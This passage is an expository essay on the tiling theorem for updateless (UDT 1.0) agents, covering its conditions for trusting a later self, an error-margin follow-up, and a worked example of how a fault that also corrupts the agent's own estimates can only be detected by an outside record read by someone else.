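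### What the main theorem assumes about the later self

In their main theorem, the agent reasons about how her later self decides. The theorem states that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes about the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification forces one response to some other observation, and that response is not itself a modification | Nothing about its quality |
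| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as getting that response unforced | Nothing about its quality |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "my later self picks its part of the best joint plan" at least as highly as the best joint plan | The pick is as good as the best option |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best separately also belongs to the best joint plan | The rule selects the right action |
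| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that she will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects | The later self applies the rule without error |

Suppose that a modification would force the later self to do *x*. The proof compares it with ordinary actions.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing *x* is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical from outside, together with a later self that does *x* anyway.
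2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, on the supposition that the later self picks its part of the best pair, whatever that turns out to be.
4. By Action Coordination, that part is what the later self's own rule selects.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that her later self will follow the rule, so the supposition adds nothing. Forcing *x* is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

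The agent must be certain that no fault will interfere, though she need not know which action her later self will take. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is the second form of the self-correctness assumption, held with probability 1. Demski and colleagues also assume that the hardware runs the program faithfully and that every modification works.

In the delegation example, these conditions require *e* to be zero. Suppose *e* is 0.3 because the later self sometimes fails to follow its rule. Delegating is worth 10 on the supposition that the later self follows the rule, but only 7 without that supposition. Step 5 fails, and the agent rightly prefers the sure 8. If *e* is 0.1, step 5 still fails, but delegating is worth 9, so the agent should trust her later self. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for trust.

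Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weak points. Faith in Joint Argmax is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. This comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle, because the agent needn't foresee her action but must judge its value as accurately as if she did. They expect that later work can relax the limits on modification, though not completely for an agent that learns. The consequences of a permanent modification never end, so she can't finish finding out whether it was a good idea.

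The difficulty Garrabrant found in combining logical induction with plans made in advance also remains. Updateless reasoning gives authority to the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to defer to its later, better-informed beliefs whenever that benefits it. They have conjectures about how to arrange this but have not proved a theorem.

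An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the certainties with margins of error. With utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, it bounds what the agent could expect to gain by modifying herself:

$$\text{gain from modification} \leq \varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_K$$

The first term covers misjudging the value of the later choice. The second covers the chance that the rule's choice doesn't fit the best joint plan, and the third the chance that the later self departs from the rule. The errors simply add, so the agent has little to gain from interfering with a nearly reliable later self. This part of the argument is short and easy to check. The follow-up also argues that the errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns, but this needs many more assumptions, including that her estimates come to match the rewards she receives.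 Such shrinkage is plausible for errors that come from too little thought or experience, but learning won't reduce errors caused by something like a cosmic ray that strikes once in a million decisions.

### When the fault reaches the estimate

So far, the agent's estimate of *e* in the delegation example has been correct. Now suppose that the same fault can damage both her later decisions and her present estimate. She estimates 5 percent whether or not she has the fault, but her later self errs 5 percent of the time if she is sound and 60 percent if she is damaged. Either way, she calculates that delegating is worth 9.5, so she delegates. If she is damaged, she gets 4 on average, half of what she could have had by fixing the action.

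She might try to allow for this. Let *d* be the chance that she is damaged. Delegating is then worth

$$9.5(1-d) + 4d = 9.5 - 5.5d$$

which is more than 8 if *d* is below about 27 percent. But now she needs an estimate of *d*, and the fault may have corrupted that as well. Her estimate of *e* can't help her, because she would arrive at 5 percent in either condition:

$$P(\text{damaged} \mid \text{estimates 5 percent}) = \frac{d \times 1}{d \times 1 + (1-d) \times 1} = d$$

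She could add a further allowance for errors in her estimate of *d*, but she would have to estimate those errors too. The calculation still shows that she should delegate if *e* is below 0.2, but it no longer justifies believing that *e* is below 0.2, so it doesn't justify delegating. The follow-up's bound has the same limitation. Every term in it is one of the agent's own probabilities, which the follow-up counts as an advantage because she can apply the bound without outside help. But a damaged agent can also apply it and conclude that she has nothing to gain from a repair.

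Better evidence would have to come from something that the fault doesn't affect in the same way. Suppose a separate device has recorded her last hundred delegated decisions. The record would contain about 5 errors if she is sound and about 60 if she is damaged, so anyone who could read it could tell which she is. She could do this herself only if the damage has left her able to count the errors and draw the obvious conclusion. Otherwise, someone else would have to read the record for her.

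Doubts about her present reasoning don't automatically favour fixing the action either, because she has to choose that action with the reasoning she doubts. Suppose damage also makes her misjudge the fixed action, so that what she takes for a sure 8 yields 2. Delegating is then better whether she is sound (9.5 against 8) or damaged (4 against 2), so she doesn't need to know *d*. If the damage will be gone by tomorrow, she has even more reason to wait.
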